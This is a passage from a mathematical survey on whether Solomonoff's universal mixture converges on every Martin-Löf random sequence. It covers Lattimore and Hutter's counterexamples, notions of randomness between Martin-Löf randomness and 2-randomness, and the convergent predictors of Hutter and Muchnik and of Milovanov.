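and since ν(x1) < ν(x)/3, this is more than w·ν(x)/(12·M̄(x)). All sequences that begin with x0 lie to the left of α, so ν(x) is at least 2⁻ⁿ. M(x) is at most twice that, and M̄(x) is no larger than M(x). So the excess is at least w/24.

In general M(1|x) need not equal ½, but by assumption the difference tends to zero. So from some point on, M̄ gives the last 1 of every run a probability of at least ½ + w/48. It gives each of the other 1s in a run a probability of at least ½ minus an error that tends to zero.

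Now consider a gambler who bets according to M̄ at fair odds. At the last 1 of a run, the gambler's capital grows at least by the factor

J = 1 + w/24.

These gains alone are consistent with the randomness of α. The gambler can lose money at the 0s, and since M̄ is at most M, the capital never exceeds one unit along α. The contradiction comes from the timing of the gains, because a sudden increase in capital can show that a run of 1s has ended.

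### Encoding α in too few bits

Because M̄ is universal, the gambler's capital also stays above some positive number. Lattimore and Hutter can therefore divide its possible values into finitely many bands, where the top of each band is √J times its bottom. They record which band the capital is in at the end of each run. They choose the highest band that keeps containing a positive share of the run ends, and call its bottom c. The capital is then at most √J·c at all but a vanishing share of the run ends.

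If a run ends in the chosen band, the capital just before the last 1 was at most √J·c/J = c/√J, which is below c. So the capital typically passes c at the last 1 of the run. A program that knows the bits of α so far can detect this by computing increasing lower bounds on M̄, and conclude that the next bit is a 0.

Lattimore and Hutter use this to make an altered copy of α. They replace a 0 with a 1 wherever the capital signals the end of a run in this way. The following example uses c = 0.60 and much larger jumps than would occur in practice:

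| Step | Bit of α | Capital after the step | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

The 0s at steps 3 and 5 become 1s because the capital has just passed 0.60. The 0 at step 8 stays because the capital was only 0.55 at the end of the preceding run.

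A program can recover α from the altered copy one bit at a time. A 0 in the copy always stands for a 0. A 1 that follows a 0 of α stands for a 1, because only 0s at the end of a run change. For any other 1 in the copy, the program runs two searches in parallel:

- If M(x0) turns out to be above 2⁻ⁿ, the bit of α is 1, by the definition of α.
- If the capital after x turns out to be above c, the bit of α is 0.

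Both searches use only lower bounds, and exactly one of them succeeds. At step 2 of the example, the capital is only 0.50, so the search on the capital never succeeds. Instead, the program finds that M(10) is above ¼ and writes a 1. At step 3, it finds that the capital after two bits is above 0.60, so it writes a 0.

This method fails in runs where the capital passes c before the last 1 or ends above the chosen band. The program therefore receives a second list that marks these exceptional runs, in which every 1 in the copy stands for a 1. The list adds little to the length of the description because exceptional runs become rare. The choice of c ensures that the share of runs ending above the band tends to zero. The capital passes c early only if small forecasting errors accumulate over a long run. Since these errors tend to zero, for any fixed k this eventually stops happening in runs of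 at most k bits. In a random sequence, only a share 2⁻ᵏ of the runs are longer than k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the share of exceptional runs tends to zero.

The altered copy contains more 1s than 0s, which makes it compressible. A million bits of α contain about 250,000 runs. If a tenth of the runs end with a signal, about 25,000 of the 0s become 1s, and the share of 1s rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. A standard code for such a sequence needs about 0.9982 bits per symbol. This saves about 1,800 bits per million, while the code adds only about ten bits and a constant.

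The true share of signals may be far smaller, but it exceeds some positive number for infinitely many n. For large enough n of this kind, the number of bits saved is greater than the number needed for the list of exceptions and all the constants. A program much shorter than n bits would then print the first n bits of α. A program of ℓ bits adds 2^(−ℓ) to the machine version of M, so M would exceed every constant multiple of 2⁻ⁿ along α, and α would not be random. Since α is random, M does not converge on α.

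### The size and frequency of the errors

Unlike Hutter and Muchnik's constructive proof, the proof for all mixtures doesn't quantify the errors, because it derives a contradiction from assuming convergence without finding the steps at which M is wrong. If ν has a small weight, such as w = 2⁻²⁰, the factor J exceeds 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is enough for a contradiction in the limit but undetectable in any realistic amount of data.

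The journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), strengthens the theorem. For every universal mixture there is a random sequence and an ε > 0 such that the on-sequence forecast differs from ½ by more than ε at a set of steps with positive *upper density*. That is, for some fixed share, such as one percent, at least that share of the first n forecasts are wrong by more than ε for infinitely many n. The errors do not become rare, although ε and the share may be extremely small.

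The journal version also extends the result to mixtures with rescaled forecasts, so lost probability alone does not explain the failure to converge.

Hutter and Muchnik had already shown that M can converge on a sequence that is not random. Lattimore and Hutter show that, for a fair coin, there is a non-random sequence on which all universal semimeasures converge. The sequence comes from a source that produces a 1 at step t with probability ½ + 1/(2√t). Each universal semimeasure converges to the source's probabilities with probability one, and there are only countably many of them, so with probability one they all converge on the same sequence. The source's probabilities tend to ½, so the forecasts for both symbols do too. But the bias shrinks so slowly that, by Vovk's criterion, no sequence is random for both this source and a fair coin.

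In a million steps, this source produces about 501,000 1s on average. The surplus of 1,000 is twice the standard deviation for a fair coin, which is not extraordinary at any one step. A sequence can therefore contain a pattern that a gambler can exploit without limit, even though every universal predictor converges on it. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a reason to doubt that the sequences on which M converges have an elegant description.

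### Saarinen's extension to biased sources

Lattimore and Hutter proved their theorems for a fair coin. Saarinen extends the easier one to every computable source μ whose next-bit probabilities always lie between ε and 1 − ε. For every universal mixture M and every such source, there is a μ-random sequence on which M's forecasts for the two symbols do not both converge to the true probabilities.

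The proof uses Saarinen's version of α, so a 1 after the bits x is now justified if M(x0) > μ(x0). A program can confirm the inequality by comparing lower bounds on M with upper bounds on μ, which exist because μ is computable. Every such α contains infinitely many 0s, because if it continued with 1s forever, it would be computable and have probability zero under μ, and so would not be random.

At each 0 in α, the fraction of its probability that M loses is at least

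w(τ)·w(μ)·μ(1|x),

which is more than w(τ)·w(μ)·ε. For a coin that gives a 1 with probability ¼, the bound is a quarter of the product of the two weights, compared with half of it for a fair coin.

This extension applies to all mixtures, so any single mixture M fails for every source that meets the condition, though on a sequence that depends on both M and the source. Saarinen's extension of Hutter and Muchnik's on-sequence theorem is proved only in a weaker form: for each such source, some universal semimeasure fails on-sequence. The theorem as stated claims that one universal semimeasure M fails for all these sources, but both proofs fix the source first and then use it to build the predictor. The constructive proof gives most of the predictor's weight to a hypothesis about the sequences to the left of α, weighted by that source, and no predictor can give most of its weight to two different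 hypotheses. The non-constructive proof mixes M with a semimeasure that also depends on the source, and it does not determine which of the two predictors fails.

Saarinen leaves open whether every mixture fails on-sequence for sources other than a fair coin and reports that the existing proofs were hard to extend. The encoding argument depends on the fair coin both when it uses the frequencies of runs in a random sequence to show that exceptions are rare and when it compares the length of the description with one bit per symbol. A source whose probabilities depend on the past need not have stable frequencies. A random sequence for a biased coin is compressible, so a description shorter than one bit per symbol no longer contradicts its randomness.

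### Universal semimeasures that are not mixtures

Some universal semimeasures are not mixtures, and neither of Lattimore and Hutter's proofs applies to them. Every universal M dominates τ and ν, but the proofs use more than dominance. The easier proof requires M to lose at least a fixed fraction of what τ loses after each string. Dominance gives a lower bound on M's values, but not on its loss at each step. The on-sequence proof subtracts part of ν from M. If ν is a component of M, this only reduces ν's weight. Otherwise the difference may not be a semimeasure, and a program may be unable to approximate it from below.

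Saarinen's conclusion describes the off-sequence result as holding for every universal semimeasure, but the proof assumes that τ is a component of M, so it covers only mixtures.

Changing a single value of any mixture M gives a trivial example of a universal semimeasure that is not a mixture. The change replaces M(empty), the value on the empty string, with M(0) + M(1). The result is still lower semicomputable and still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but it loses no probability at the first step. A mixture must lose some there, because one of its components gives the empty string probability 1 and every other string probability 0. The change does not help with convergence, since it leaves all forecasts from the second step on the same. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask for a nontrivial example, one that is not essentially a mixture.

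To converge for both symbols on its own α, a universal semimeasure would have to differ from a mixture at infinitely many places. τ loses about half of its remaining probability at each 0 in such an α, while M's relative loss would have to tend to zero. Subtracting w·τ from M would then violate the semimeasure inequality infinitely often for any weight w > 0. Changing a mixture on finitely many strings therefore cannot make it converge in this way. Lattimore and Hutter list as an open problem whether there exists a universal semimeasure that converges on-sequence on every random sequence of a fair coin.

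## How random a sequence must be for prediction to converge, and what could produce a bad one

The sequence α passes every effective test of randomness, yet it follows a definite rule. If x is the first n − 1 bits, the next bit is 1 exactly when M(x0) exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. A program can keep raising a lower bound on M(x0) and halt once the bound exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. This program halts if the next bit is 1 and runs forever if it is 0. A machine with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, could therefore print α by using the oracle once per bit. Tests that may use the same oracle rule out α, along with every other sequence on which M fails.

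### Tests that use the halting problem

A sequence is *2-random* for a source μ if it passes every Martin-Löf test whose program may consult a halting oracle. For a fair coin, α fails such a test, in which list k contains only the first k bits of α. The sequences that begin with this string have probability 2⁻ᵏ, as a test requires. The same construction rules out every limit-computable sequence. There are still only countably many tests, so the 2-random sequences have total probability one.

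As Lattimore and Hutter report, Miyabe proved in 2011 that every universal semimeasure converges on every 2-random sequence. One can see why from the test that worked for computable predictors, in which a program adds up the Hellinger distances hₜ between the forecasts and the true probabilities. The test failed for M because a program can approach M's values only from below, but a machine with the oracle can calculate them. It uses the oracle to check whether the lower bound on M(x) ever exceeds ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the result, and so on. Twenty checks determine M(x) to within a millionth. The machine can then calculate M's forecasts and the distances that the test adds up.

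The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the Hellinger sum H is finite on every 2-random sequence. The argument works for every computable source, and M's forecasts converge for all symbols, including those that do not occur.

The bound on H in terms of the randomness deficiency carries over too, with description length and deficiency now measured using programs that can use the oracle. The deficiency of α is then infinite, although it is at most zero when measured using programs without the oracle.

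### When the gambler's capital settles

2-randomness is enough for convergence, but a weaker condition may also be enough. We can look for one in the gambler's capital, the ratio of M to λ. If the capital converges, the ratio of its successive values tends to 1 and M's on-sequence forecasts tend to ½.

The quotient of successive values of the capital can also tend to 1 when the capital never settles. For example, a capital of 1.5 + 0.5·sin(ln n) moves between 1 and 2 forever, but ever more slowly. A condition that makes the capital settle is therefore sufficient for on-sequence convergence, but it might exclude some sequences on which M converges.

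By Lester Dubins's inequality, the probability that a gambler's capital climbs from below c to above d at least k times is at most (c/d)ᵏ. Ten climbs from below 1 to above 2 therefore have a probability of less than one in a thousand. If a program can calculate the capital, it can also list the strings on which the capital makes k climbs. These strings can be used to build a Martin-Löf test, so the capital converges along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

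For M, a program may count a climb that later turns out not to have happened. Suppose the current lower bounds on the capital are 0.9 after 50 symbols and 2.1 after 80. The program counts a climb from below 1 to above 2. If the first bound later rises to 1.5, there was no such climb, but the program cannot remove the string from its list.

### Two notions between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness

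*Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) defines *weak 2-randomness* using tests whose lists have probabilities that tend to zero but need not stay below 2⁻ᵏ or any other computable bound. A sequence is weakly 2-random if no such test includes it in every list. Every 2-random sequence is weakly 2-random, because a machine with the oracle can search such a test for lists whose probabilities are below ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and these lists form a test with the usual bounds.

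α is not weakly 2-random. Let list n contain the first n bits of every approximation to α from stage n onward. The approximations converge to α, so α is the only sequence that is on all the lists, and the probabilities of the lists tend to zero. A program cannot tell how fast they do so because it cannot tell when the bits of α have settled.

*Density randomness* is a weaker requirement. Miyabe, Nies and Zhang (2014) define it in *Using almost-everywhere theorems from analysis to study randomness*, with the help of a theorem that Henri Lebesgue published in 1904. If a program lists strings and deletes every sequence that begins with one of them, the sequences that remain form an *effectively closed class*. For a sequence ω in the class, the *density* is the share of all sequences beginning with ω's first n bits that remain in the class. Lebesgue's theorem implies that this share tends to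 1 as n grows, except for a set of ω with probability zero. A sequence is density random if it is Martin-Löf random and the share tends to 1 in every effectively closed class that contains it. The first condition is necessary because some sequences meet the second but violate the law of large numbers.

α fails this requirement too. A program can remove all sequences to the left of α, because the approximations to α eventually move past each of them. Among the sequences that share the first n bits of α, the removed share is β, the number whose binary digits are the bits of α after step n. Whenever the next bit is a 1, β is at least ½. This happens at half of all steps, so the remaining share does not tend to 1.

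Miyabe and colleagues also explain why every weakly 2-random sequence is density random. For any class and any q below 1, the set of sequences in the class at which the density keeps returning to q or less has probability zero. This set is simple enough for weak 2-randomness to exclude, because a program can confirm that at least a given share has been removed.

| Kind of randomness | Is α random in this sense? | Does M converge on all such sequences? |
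|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf random | Yes | No universal mixture does |
| Density random | No | Open |
| Weakly 2-random | No | Open |
| 2-random | No | Every universal semimeasure does |

Each kind of randomness in the table includes all the kinds below it, and for a fair coin each has probability one.

### A convergence theorem for martingales

Density randomness matters for prediction because a Martin-Löf random sequence is density random if and only if every lower semicomputable martingale converges along it. A *martingale* is a gambler's capital when its expected value stays constant, whereas the expected value of a supermartingale may fall. Andrews, Cai, Diamondstone, Lempp and Miller proved the convergence theorem in 2012, and Miyabe and colleagues published it with their permission.

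One direction has a short proof. For an effectively closed class, the removed share is a lower semicomputable martingale. On a Martin-Löf random sequence in the class, this share comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If it converges, its limit is therefore zero, so the density tends to 1.

For the other direction, suppose a martingale L oscillates by more than ε along a random sequence Z. Let Lₜ be the approximation to L at stage t. A program searches for strings on which L eventually exceeds Lₜ by more than ε, records the stage at which this happens, and then searches the extensions of those strings in the same way, starting from that stage. It finds infinitely many such strings along Z, because each Lₜ is computable and converges along Z, while L repeatedly exceeds it by more than ε.

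The difference between two approximations is also a martingale, and a martingale that starts with little capital can exceed ε only with small probability. The probabilities of the listed strings therefore add up to at most L(empty)/ε + 1. With L(empty) = 1 and ε = 0.1, the total is at most 11.

The program then removes a share 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences that begin with each listed string. The removed sequences have a total probability of at most 11 · 2⁻ᵏ, so up to a constant factor, the sets removed for different k form a Martin-Löf test. Z passes this test, so for some k it is not removed. But infinitely many of its initial parts have lost at least a share 2⁻ᵏ of their extensions. Z therefore belongs to an effectively closed class whose density along Z does not tend to 1. The full proof also handles strings that leave the list when a shorter string qualifies under better bounds.

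The theorem applies to one of the semimeasures that Hutter and Muchnik used to make a universal predictor fail. Their ν(x) is the probability under λ that a sequence starts with x and lies to the left of α. The values of ν on the one-symbol extensions of x sum to ν(x), so ν/λ is a martingale. Miyabe and colleagues use essentially the same function, with a different random number in place of α, as an example of a bounded martingale that diverges. The ratio ν/λ oscillates only on α, because every other sequence eventually differs from α, and from then on the ratio is 1 if the sequence lies to the left of α and 0 if it lies to the right.

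### Why the theorem does not cover M

M's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than one, so M/λ is a supermartingale but not a martingale, and the theorem does not apply to it. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one would fix this, but the result would no longer be lower semicomputable.

The proof does not extend to supermartingales in any obvious way, because the difference between two approximations need not be a supermartingale. Let S be a capital that equals 1 on every string, and let Sₜ be 1 on strings of up to t bits and 0 on longer ones. Each Sₜ is a supermartingale. But S₉ − S₅ is 0 on strings of up to five bits and 1 on strings of six to nine bits, so it is not a supermartingale, because it rises from 0 to 1 on every sequence. The program in the proof would list longer and longer prefixes of every sequence, and the probabilities of the listed strings would add up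 to infinity, even though S never changes.

One could easily choose better approximations for this S, but the problem is harder to avoid with M. A program on the universal machine may print x and then compute for a very long time before printing another bit. Until it prints that bit, its probability counts toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1), and there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

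Lattimore and Hutter asked whether some universal semimeasure converges on all weakly 2-random sequences, or on all sequences in some other class between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness. If the theorem held for supermartingales, every universal semimeasure would converge on-sequence on all density random sequences, and therefore on all weakly 2-random ones. As it stands, the theorem does not answer the question. Nor does the definition of weak 2-randomness answer it directly, because showing that the capital oscillates requires showing that it keeps falling below some value c, and lower bounds can never confirm that it is below c.

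### No computable source produces bad sequences

A sequence is *bad* if it is random for a fair coin but M's forecasts do not converge to ½ on it. By Solomonoff's theorem, a fair coin produces a bad sequence with probability zero. Bad sequences would still matter if some other ordinary process produced them regularly.

A computable source P produces a bad sequence with probability zero. With probability one, a sequence from P is random for P, and M's forecasts on it converge to P's. If the sequence is also random for a fair coin, then by Vovk's criterion P's forecasts on it converge to ½, so M's do too.

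For example, a coin that gives heads with probability 0.6 produces a bad sequence with probability zero, because its sequences almost surely violate the law of large numbers for a fair coin. A coin whose probability of heads on flip t is ½ + 1/(4t) has the same random sequences as a fair coin, but its probabilities tend to ½, and M's predictions also converge to ½ with probability one.

The two inequalities that Hutter and Muchnik use to define universality and randomness give a numerical version. Let w be P's weight in M, and let ω be a sequence with randomness deficiency d for a fair coin. Then

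P(ω₁…ωₙ) ≤ M(ω₁…ωₙ)/w ≤ (2ᵈ/w) · 2⁻ⁿ.

So the probability P gives to any prefix of ω is at most 2ᵈ/w times the probability a fair coin gives it. The deficiency of α is at most zero, so a source with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ produces the first 1,000 bits of α with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Only a source with a smaller weight can have a higher limit, for instance one whose program contains a long table of α's bits.

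The inequality also shows that if a set of fair-coin-random sequences has probability zero under a fair coin, it has probability zero under every computable source. This holds whether or not M converges on these sequences. The result extends to sources whose parameters are drawn at random. For example, if a source draws a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then flips that coin, its forecasts follow Laplace's rule, so the whole process is computable.

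In *Analytical approach to algorithmic randomness*, Miyabe (2013) argues from convergence on 2-random sequences that, in a certain sense, no computable method can distinguish between a sequence being drawn at random from μ and M's forecasts approaching μ. Miyabe then asks why one should refuse to call M's forecasts probabilities. The argument is plausible in going from randomness to convergence, since a computable source has zero probability of producing a random sequence on which M fails. It is weaker in going from convergence to randomness, because M's forecasts also approach ½ on sequences from Lattimore and Hutter's coin with a slowly fading bias, and a program can tell those sequences apart from fair coin flips.

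### A source that can solve the halting problem

A machine with a halting oracle can print α, and so produce a bad sequence with certainty. Solomonoff's theorem does not apply to such a source because it is not computable.

The oracle is also necessary for α, because any device that prints α supplies enough information to decide whether any given program halts. Miyabe and colleagues cite a result by Bienvenu and others that a program can use a Martin-Löf random sequence to solve the halting problem exactly when the density in some effectively closed class comes arbitrarily close to zero along that sequence. α meets this condition because it contains arbitrarily long runs of 1s, and at the start of a run of k 1s, at most 2⁻ᵏ of the sequences that agree with α up to that point lie to its right.

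An ordinary program can print approximations to α, but it has to revise them. If it must commit to each bit after a computable waiting time, its output is a computable sequence rather than α, and M learns to predict that sequence with near certainty.

Other bad sequences may contain less information than α, but by Miyabe's theorem each of them fails some test that uses the halting oracle. Producing α takes no more computing power than the ideal forecaster has in this theory, since anyone who could evaluate M exactly could calculate α.

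## Predictors built to converge on every random sequence

M fails to converge on some random sequences because it mixes in semimeasures that are not measures, and some of these influence its predictions forever. In 2004 Hutter and Muchnik fixed this with a different mixture, W, which eventually drops every such semimeasure. W's predictions converge to those of any computable source on every sequence that is random for that source, but W is not universal. Alexey Milovanov later achieved the same convergence without a mixture, by predicting with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far.

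### A mixture of computable measures only

Let ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … be a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Some of them are measures and therefore computable. Hutter and Muchnik give νᵢ the weight vᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ/i⁶ and define

D(x) = Σ vᵢ·νᵢ(x),

where the sum includes only those i for which νᵢ is a measure. No term loses probability, so dividing D by its value on the empty string gives a measure with the same forecasts. D dominates every computable measure, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to it.

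But no program can compute D, or even approximate it from below, because no program can determine which νᵢ are measures. Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that D is not limit-computable either, and they use it only as a step toward W.

If D were computable, its convergence on every random sequence would follow from the lemma that turns a bound on an average into a bound for each sequence. Hutter and Muchnik instead apply this lemma to finite mixtures that approach D. Let Dⱼ be the mixture of the measures among ν₁, …, νⱼ, rescaled so that the empty string has probability 1. Each Dⱼ is computable. Computing it requires knowing which of the first j semimeasures are measures, but this takes only j yes-or-no answers. Some program contains the correct answers, even if nobody can say which program it is.

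### From μ to D, one hypothesis at a time

Let k be the index of the true source, so that μ = νₖ, and let ω be a μ-random sequence with randomness deficiency d. The proof compares μ with Dₖ, then Dₖ with Dₖ₊₁, and so on toward D.

Since Dₖ dominates μ with weight vₖ and both are computable, the exponential form of the bound applies. It limits their Hellinger sum along ω to ln(1/vₖ), which is 0.69k + 6 ln k, plus 1.39 for each bit of deficiency and for each bit of the program that calculates the sum. This program needs k bits to record which semimeasures are measures and about 2 log₂ k bits for k itself. Altogether, the Hellinger sum between μ and Dₖ is at most

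3k + 1.39·d + constant.

Each further step adds one hypothesis. If νⱼ is not a measure, Dⱼ is the same as Dⱼ₋₁. If it is a measure, its weight is so small that the expected Hellinger sum between Dⱼ₋₁ and Dⱼ is at most a constant times vⱼ/vₖ when μ generates the data. The lemma turns this into a bound for ω by multiplying it by 2 to the power of d plus the length of the program, which is about j + 2 log₂ j + 2 log₂ k. The factor 2ʲ, which comes from the j yes-or-no answers, cancels the factor 2⁻ʲ in the weight. What remains is

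constant · k⁸ · 2^(k+d) / j⁴.

The weights have to decrease this fast for the proof to work. With weights like 1/j², the bounds would grow exponentially with j.

Hellinger distances are squared quantities, so the distance between Dₖ and D can exceed the sum of the distances between neighboring mixtures. Hutter and Muchnik show that multiplying the distance at step j by 3j² before adding is enough to correct for this. The bounds then decrease like 1/j² and have a finite sum, so the Hellinger sum between Dₖ and D along ω is at most

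constant · k⁷ · 2^(k+d).

Both bounds are finite on every μ-random sequence, so D's forecasts converge to μ's for every symbol. For k = 10 and d = 0, ignoring constants, the first bound is 30 and the second is about 10 billion. Ten more bits of deficiency add about 14 to the first and multiply the second by 1,024. An index near 1,000 takes about ten bits to write, so the second bound is doubly exponential in the length of μ's description. The second bound proves convergence but is too large to limit the errors in any realistic amount of data. Hutter and Muchnik also leave open whether D's on-sequence forecasts converge to μ's in ratio.

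### Trimming a semimeasure to a quasimeasure

To get a predictor that a program can approximate from below, Hutter and Muchnik add hypotheses that are almost measures. A *quasimeasure* is either a measure or a function that satisfies three conditions for some length n:

- it loses no probability on the way from the empty string to strings of length n,
- it is zero on all longer strings,
- it gives the empty string a probability above 1 − 1/n and at most 1.

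A program can trim any lower semicomputable semimeasure ν to a quasimeasure. At each stage it finds the greatest length m at which its current lower bounds for all strings of length m add up to more than 1 − 1/m. It keeps the bounds for these strings, gives each shorter string the sum of the values of its extensions of length m, and assigns zero to all longer strings. If this would reduce any value from an earlier stage, the program keeps the old values until it has better bounds.

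For example, take the toy semimeasure that starts with probability 8/8, loses 1/8 at each of the first two steps and produces no strings longer than two bits. Its probabilities add up to 6/8 at length 2, which is more than 1 − 1/2, and to zero at length 3. Trimming it gives the following tree:

```
                    (empty)  6/8
                  /              \
            0  4/8                1  2/8
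           /      \              /      \
      00  2/8   01  2/8     10  1/8   11  1/8
```

After a 1, the trimmed version predicts each symbol with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and after two symbols it makes no more predictions.

If ν is a measure, its lower bounds at any length eventually add up to more than 1 − 1/m, so m grows without limit and trimming leaves ν unchanged. If ν is not a measure, some fixed amount of probability is missing from some length onward, and m stops growing. For instance, a semimeasure that loses one percent at the first step and nothing afterward is kept only up to length 99.

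Trimming also removes ν, the hypothesis about sequences to the left of α that Hutter and Muchnik used to make a universal predictor fail. At every length, the probabilities ν assigns add up to α, read as a binary number. If this number is 0.7, the trimmed version is zero on all strings longer than three bits. Without trimming, ν keeps its influence along the whole of α.

### Why W converges to D

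W is the mixture of all the trimmed semimeasures, with the same weights vᵢ as before. A program can trim every νᵢ in parallel, so W is lower semicomputable. W differs from D only in including trimmed hypotheses that are not measures, and each of these is zero on all sufficiently long strings. The longer x is, the higher the index of the first such hypothesis that still contributes to W(x).

The remaining hypotheses have little weight, but D(x) also shrinks as x grows, and a hypothesis with a small weight could still give x far more probability than D does. This cannot happen along a μ-random sequence. There, each νᵢ is at most a constant times i²·M, while M is at most 2ᵈ·μ, and μ is at most D/vₖ. Multiplying by the weights shows that the remaining hypotheses contribute at most

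constant · (2ᵈ/vₖ) · Σ 2⁻ⁱ/i⁴

times D(x), where the sum starts at the first index that still contributes. As this index grows, the sum tends to zero, so W/D tends to 1. The forecasts of W and D therefore converge to each other, both on-sequence and off-sequence. Since D converges to μ, W does too.

Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any rate for the convergence of W to D. The rate depends on the lengths at which the hypotheses that are not measures vanish, and no computable function of i bounds that length for the i-th hypothesis. If such a function existed, a program could identify the measures in the list by checking which trimmed versions last beyond the bound. It could then mix those measures into a computable predictor that dominates every computable measure, but Putnam's argument shows that no such predictor exists.

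### What W gives up

Like M, W is lower semicomputable and has limit-computable forecasts. W can also be rescaled into a limit-computable measure that converges on every random sequence, whereas Lattimore and Hutter showed that rescaling a universal mixture does not achieve this.

This convergence comes with a weaker bound on the average error. The expected Hellinger sum for W is at most ln(1/vₖ), which grows in proportion to k, while the bound for M grows only with the logarithm of k. For a source with index 1,000, the bound is about 735 for W and about 14 plus a constant for M, where the constant depends on the choice of M.

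W also does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures. To show this, Hutter and Muchnik use a diagonal argument against each finite mixture Dⱼ. They build a computable sequence whose first n bits have a probability of at most about 4 · 2⁻ⁿ under Dⱼ. A program for this sequence needs little more than the j yes-or-no answers, so M gives every initial part of it a probability of at least a constant times 2⁻ʲ/j². If n is large enough, only the measures among the first j hypotheses still contribute to W, and their contribution is tiny compared with M. The later hypotheses have too little weight to make up for this. Up to a constant, W is then at most

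(j² + 1) · 2⁻ʲ · M.

The factor is about 0.0004 for j = 20 and below two billionths for j = 40. No fixed weight works for every j, so W does not dominate M.

This loss does not affect data from the sources that the theory is about. Along every sequence that is random for some computable source μ, M is at most a constant times μ, and μ is at most W/vₖ, so W stays above a fixed fraction of M. W/M can become arbitrarily small only along sequences that are not random for any computable source. Hutter and Muchnik construct such a sequence for D, on which D/M tends to zero. The main loss is therefore a good bound for sources with a large index. But because W is not universal, its convergence does not settle whether some universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence.

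### Predicting with the best explanation

Milovanov's predictor uses only one hypothesis at a time. In Milovanov (2020), *Prediction and MDL for Infinite Sequences*, the rule gives each computable measure Q the score

3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x),

where x is the data so far and K(Q) is the length of the shortest program for Q. The predictor chooses a measure with the lowest score and uses its forecast for the next symbol.

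The rule is a version of the *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which selects the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. One can describe x by giving a program for Q, which takes K(Q) bits, and then encoding x using Q, which takes about −log₂ Q(x) bits. Standard MDL minimizes the sum of these lengths. Milovanov adds 2K(Q) to the sum to penalize complex hypotheses more heavily.

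Suppose the fair coin has a 5-bit program, a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.9 has a 12-bit program, and exactly a tenth of the observed symbols are 1s. The scores are then:

| Symbols seen | Fair coin | Coin with 90 percent 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| 40 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| 100 | 115.0 | 82.9 |

If these are the only two candidates, the predictor uses the fair coin at first and switches to the biased one after about 40 symbols. A mixture would shift its forecasts gradually instead.

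### Why the squared errors have a finite sum

Let ω be a μ-random sequence with deficiency d, and let x be one of its initial parts. Because M is at most 2ᵈ·μ along ω, the score of μ is at most

3K(μ) + d − log₂ M(x).

M dominates every computable measure Q with a weight of about 2^(−K(Q)), so the score of Q is at least

2K(Q) − log₂ M(x) − constant.

A measure Q can therefore win only if K(Q) is at most (3K(μ) + d)/2 plus a constant, so there are only finitely many possible winners for the entire sequence.

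The list may contain measures for which ω is not random. For any such measure Q, the ratio M/Q tends to infinity along ω, so Q's score eventually stays above μ's and the predictor never uses Q again. From then on, ω is random for every measure that the predictor uses. By Vovk's theorem, the forecasts of each of these measures converge to μ's, and because there are only finitely many of them, the predictor's forecasts converge too.

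Milovanov also bounds the total error. Whenever Q wins, neither Q nor μ gives x much less probability than M does. The averaging argument behind Vovk's theorem then limits the sum of the squared differences between their forecasts up to that point to a constant times K(μ) + d. The bound does not cover the forecast that Q is about to make, but its squared error is at most 1. Adding up the bounds for all possible winners shows that the sum of squared errors along ω is at most

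constant · (K(μ) + d) · 2^((3K(μ) + d)/2).

Since a deficiency of d has probability at most 2⁻ᵈ, averaging over all sequences gives an expected total of at most a constant times K(μ)·2^(1.5K(μ)).

The extra penalty keeps the list finite. In standard MDL the score contains K(Q) only once, and the comparison with M cancels it, so the proof gives no limit on the complexity of the winners. Any coefficient above 1 is enough for convergence on each random sequence. Counting winners in this way bounds the average only for coefficients above 2, because otherwise the number of possible winners grows with d at least as fast as the probability of deficiency d shrinks. Other proofs show that the expected total is finite for every coefficient of at least 1, which includes standard MDL. Hutter also proved in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) that, for any countable class containing the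 true measure, the predictions of standard MDL about the entire future converge to those of the true measure with probability one.

### Is the exponential bound necessary?

Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, had already found a bound for MDL that was exponentially larger than the one for mixtures. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, improve Milovanov's bound on the average. For a score with coefficient c ≥ 1 on K(Q), the expected total squared error is at most

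336 · c · 2^(K(μ)).

With c = 3 and a 10-bit source, this is about one million, compared with 6.93 for a mixture that gives the source weight 2⁻¹⁰. An error of this order can occur for general classes of hypotheses. Li and colleagues construct finite classes in which the expected error is at least proportional to 1/w, where w is the weight of the true source. A mixture's error in these classes is at most ln(1/w).

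These classes are artificial, and it is unclear whether the predictor does equally badly when it chooses among all computable measures. Milovanov's bound is exponential because it counts every measure simple enough to be chosen, but Milovanov knows of no random sequence on which the predictor actually chooses exponentially many measures.

Milovanov proves that for some restricted classes, the number of winners is at most polynomial in the complexity of the source and the deficiency. A program must be able to list the class, and the class must contain the average of any finite set of its members. If too many measures with similar scores could win, a program could divide them into groups and average each group. Describing a group takes fewer bits than describing one of its members, and the average gives the data only slightly less probability, so some average would score better than the supposed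 winners. One such class contains the measures that a fixed formal system can prove computable, and Milovanov guesses that it includes every distribution used in practice.

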